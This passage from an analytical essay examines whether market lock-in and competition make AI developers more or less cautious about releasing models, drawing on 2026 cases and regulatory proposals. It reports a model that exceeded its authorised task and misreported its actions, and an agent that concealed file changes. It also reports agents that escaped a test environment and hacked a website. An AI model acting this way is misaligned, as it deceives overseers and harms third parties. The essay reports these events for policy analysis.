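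Some people at AI companies would hold back a dangerous model even if releasing it were profitable. Askell and colleagues treat companies as though they cared only about profit in order to examine a bad case, but they say this is unrealistic. A secure position gives managers more freedom to act on other motives, since a delay is less likely to ruin the company, but it gives careless managers the same freedom.

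Korinek and Vipra think that efforts to increase competition may "squarely collide" with efforts to make AI safe. Competition may lead developers to cut corners. Open release helps competition but may become unacceptable if models are dangerous enough. If AI comes to pose serious risks, they say, governments may have to give up some competition to protect people from greater harm. The example suggests that this alone would not be enough, because a government that protected a developer from competition would still have to make it take account of the other $100 billion.

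### What easier switching would do

Korinek and Vipra attach their warning to open release and to the compulsory sharing of research. They attach no such warning to their proposals for making it easier to change supplier, such as common standards for APIs and services that offer several developers' models for one flat fee. These proposals would affect safety through all three of the quantities that lock-in changes:

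| Quantity | Likely effect of easier switching | Effect on caution |
|---|---|---|
| V, the value of future profits | Falls, because developers have to compete harder for existing customers | Less |
| k, the share that survives an accident | Falls, because customers can leave afterwards | More |
| g, the gain from releasing early | Could rise or fall | Unclear |

The first two effects combine in the developer's loss from an accident, which is (1 − k)·V. That loss was $40 billion in the third row of the earlier table, where V was $100 billion and k was 0.6. Suppose easier switching reduces k to 0.2. If V falls only to $80 billion, the developer would lose $64 billion in an accident, so its expected loss from skipping the tests is $1.28 billion and it waits. If V falls to $45 billion, it would lose $36 billion, so its expected loss is $0.72 billion and it releases early, as before. The rule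 makes this developer more cautious as long as V stays above $50 billion.

The effect on g is harder to predict, because easier switching means that more customers leave during a delay but each departure costs less. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and would lose a tenth of its customers to a rival during three months of tests. If switching back is easy and they return when the new model comes out, the delay costs $250 million. If they become locked in to the rival for four years, it costs $4 billion, ignoring interest.

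The same is true of the customers a developer could win by hurrying. Suppose an early release attracts new customers who bring in $250 million a year and stay for four years, for a total of $1 billion. If switching becomes easier and they stay for only one year, the developer has to attract four times as many to gain as much. It might do so if many of its rivals' customers are waiting for a slightly better model, but if most are content with what they have, g falls.

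Gan suggests that arriving first matters less if customers can switch to a later model. In Gan's model, when a head start counts for half as much, the race lasts 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. But the model leaves out revenue from customers during the race, so it cannot show whether developers would hurry more to win customers who had become easier to attract.

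It would probably be safest to make it easy for customers to leave specifically after an accident. A business that has promised a minimum spend for several years may have to keep paying a developer whose model has just caused serious harm. If the contract let the business cancel without penalty in that case, k would fall, but a developer that avoided accidents would keep the revenue it needs to plan ahead. Keeping a second supplier tested and ready has a similar effect.

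This works only if the second supplier is safer, or at least different. If the leading models share the same fault, customers have no better supplier to switch to, however easy switching is. A rule that made every developer complete the same tests before release would not depend on customers leaving. No developer would lose business to a less careful rival by obeying the rule, so g would be small whether or not customers were locked in.

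## How developers have treated safety while competing

In 2026, frontier developers mostly decided for themselves how much testing a model needed before release. Several of these decisions were costly or controversial, and they give some evidence of whether a strong market position makes a developer more careful.

### OpenAI's cancelled model

In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of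 how it reported its actions.

OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. In October, its share of the businesses in Ramp's index held steady, and spending on its tokens grew faster than spending on Anthropic's. Its customers already had other new models to use, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a week before the news of the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models, followed in mid-November, at most about six weeks after customers would have received GPT-6.1.

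None of this shows how many customers GPT-6.1 Astra would have won. But the profit from releasing it on time (g in the release inequality) was probably small, and a developer with little to gain from hurrying will wait even if its market position is insecure.

Customers would also have noticed these faults. OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding agent, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). A customer whose agent changes files it was told to leave alone, and then conceals the change, has good reason to try another supplier. OpenAI may therefore have held the model back because customers could leave, rather than because it was confident they would stay. In any case, it led among consumers but trailed Anthropic among businesses.

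OpenAI had slowed down before. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" abilities in cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to a news report by Seetharaman, OpenAI also stopped much of its model development for two weeks after its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing website.

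The two-week stop followed an accident, so it shows how OpenAI reacts to one but is little evidence of its caution beforehand. The accident also happened during testing, before any customer was involved. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has since required new models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use them. The risk that customers will switch gives a developer less reason to take internal precautions like this one, which customers cannot see.

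### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

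Anthropic's new policy sets nonbinding safety goals and requires regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic would now pause only if it led the field and saw a material risk of catastrophe. This is close to an explicit statement that a developer will be more careful when its position is stronger, but the strength here is a technical lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, rather than a hold on customers.

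Anthropic's explanation fits the theory that competition leads developers to weaken their precautions. But a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for any other reason would be expected to give the same explanation, so it is not strong evidence by itself. Anthropic's position was improving at the time. It raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, and two months later it passed OpenAI in number of business customers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic loosened its policy repeatedly as its valuation rose, the opposite of what one would expect if having more to lose made a developer more careful.

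The timing has another explanation, however. A promise to pause requires nothing of a developer while models are far from the dangerous level, and in early 2026 they were getting close to it. Anthropic may have been as careful as before, but facing for the first time the prospect of having to keep its promise.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that many expected it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with business. Yet Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April. It has also disclosed that it postponed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of the weights (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*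 (2026)). The postponement is weaker evidence of concern for the public than the limited release, because stolen weights would also have hurt Anthropic's business.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its share sale that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue. It also concedes that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

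Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will unilaterally accept outside evaluators inside the company, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. In an amended filing a week later, the company said it might "imminently" reach the point described in its safety policy as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Anthropic needs self-improving models to keep up with its rivals, as Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus implies, its commercial success depends on a development that is a reason for extra precautions under its safety policy.

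A company's lawyers write such warnings partly to protect it from lawsuits, so the warnings cover events that managers may think unlikely. They are better evidence of the pressures on Anthropic than of what it will do. Mowshowitz thinks the company was also trying to look normal to investors, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes that boards estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter. If a delay cost it a quarter of that, it would lose about $4.2 billion, or 3 per cent of the $131 billion in cash it had on hand. It could easily afford this once, but it would still have to pay for the computing it has ordered, and its commitments had reached about $895 billion by November. The total cost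 would also depend on customer loyalty, because if large customers left during the delay and never came back, the loss would continue for years.

Sharma also writes that Anthropic's chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve. This makes it harder for managers to use competition as an excuse, although Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause largely because of competition.

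### Moonshot's missing training data

Moonshot took a precaution that reduced its model's capabilities, although it did not have a dominant position. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

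Keeping a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge is a precaution that suits a developer that publishes its weights. OpenAI can watch for customers who misuse its models and close their accounts, but Moonshot can do neither once people run its model on their own machines. Those users can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but it is harder for them to restore knowledge the model never acquired.

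Moonshot's revenue was a small fraction of Anthropic's, and any customer could take its model to another host, so its decision counts against the idea that only a developer with a secure market position can be careful. But the removal reduced the score's rise from one model to the next by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48, and the public still received a model far better at hacking than the last one. Few customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers, so Moonshot may have lost little business. It also had reasons to avoid a scandal whatever its market share, since American agencies were already accusing Chinese developers of copying American models.

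### Why the leaders asked for common rules

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

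A rule that applies to all developers keeps a careful one from falling behind. In Gan's model, such a rule removes far more of the risk than one lab can by slowing down alone.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models, and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

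On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

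Kaplan, of Anthropic, replied that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The Claude Sonnet models that predict text almost equally well but differ in ability support this objection.

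A limit on the ability of AI models would help rivals catch up but could make it harder for them to win customers. The leaders would have to stop at the limit while others reached it, so more companies could offer models of the highest permitted quality. But customers would have less reason to switch, because rivals could not sell a better model than the leaders'. A company that would have to spend $40,000 to switch would do so only for a lower price. A limit could therefore make a large installed base more valuable than it is now, when a better model may appear at any time.

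### Whether safety rules would keep entrants out

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its interests. In Porter's framework, Sacks is accusing the leaders of wanting to raise the seventh barrier to entry, restrictive government policy.

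One reply is that the plan applies only to frontier developers, so a start-up that builds an application on someone else's model would have no new duties. A law can also exempt small developers that train their own. California's SB-53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have excluded Moonshot when Kimi K3 came out. Moreover, some of the proposed duties would fall hardest on the companies that asked for them:

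| Proposed duty | Who would probably find it harder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and outside tests | Entrants | Much of the cost is the same for every frontier model, however few customers it has |
| Evaluators inside the company | Entrants, slightly | A small company has fewer staff to work with them |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Leaders | They are the first to have such a model |
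| Government power to block training | Entrants | Investors may not finance a newcomer that could be stopped |
| A limit on ability | Leaders | They reach it first |

If assessing and testing a frontier model cost $20 million, that would be about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter, but almost 7 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $300 million. It would also add about 14 per cent to the cost of a $140 million training run. This would not stop an entrant with rich investors, but it would put the entrant at a disadvantage, which a government could remove by paying for the tests.

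The waiting period could help entrants considerably. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model was 64 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as that lead, although it would delay only the use of a model in research. If the law bound American developers but not Chinese ones, Moonshot could use the time to catch up, so the leaders' interest in rules that apply abroad is partly commercial.

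The most serious risk to entrants may come from requirements that open-weight developers cannot meet. A developer cannot publish a model's weights if it must be able to monitor misuse or withdraw the model when it is faulty. Amodei's list includes no such requirement, but regulators could ask for one when they decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. This requirement would close the cheapest way into the market, which is to improve someone else's open model, as Cursor did.

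Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and some state laws would have been overridden. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. GovAI notes that developers' own safety frameworks served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Incumbents can comply with such laws with little extra work because they already do much of what the laws require. An entrant has to develop these practices from scratch, and the public may get little more protection than incumbents already provided voluntarily.

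### Antitrust law and joint pacing

Antitrust law allows a developer to slow down alone, but makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers can usually share test methods and warnings about dangerous faults, because each remains free to decide when to release its models. If they agreed on release dates or a ceiling on quality, they would look more like a cartel that restricts output.

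Good intentions may not protect a safety agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors who think competition is dangerous should take their case to Congress. A court might treat AI differently, especially if the agreement were narrow and independent experts set the standard, but no court appears to have ruled on such an agreement.

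Rivals may lobby together for a law, and obeying it is not in itself collusion. The leaders therefore have a reason to ask for legislation even if they do not want to exclude anyone. Altman and Brockman's proposal that developers agree among themselves is harder to carry out without the government's help. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but private parties can still sue.

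### Other explanations for the developers' conduct

To learn how market position affects a developer's care about safety, a researcher would need to observe the same developer in both a secure and an insecure position, with everything else unchanged. No frontier developer has yet had a secure position, and comparing different developers is a poor substitute because they differ in many other ways.

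Anthropic's founders started the company out of concern about AI safety, and they have kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Its restraint may therefore reflect who controls it more than how easily its customers can leave. Moonshot has different owners and operates under Chinese law.

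Developers also face different political pressures, and not all of these favour caution. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, the government designated it a national security risk. Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns of "political backlash" against its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). By contrast, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the public wanted to know why the company had not been more careful.

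The models also became more dangerous during the year. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyberattack, so the company's delays in August and September may reflect greater danger rather than a change in its market position.

Outsiders also hear more about some decisions than others. OpenAI told a newspaper why it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but a developer that cuts its tests short has no reason to announce it. Records of how long each developer tested each model, and which faults it knew about at release, would be more useful than a few well-known cases. With several years of these records, a researcher could check whether a developer tested for longer as its customers became less likely to leave, and whether its rivals did the same.
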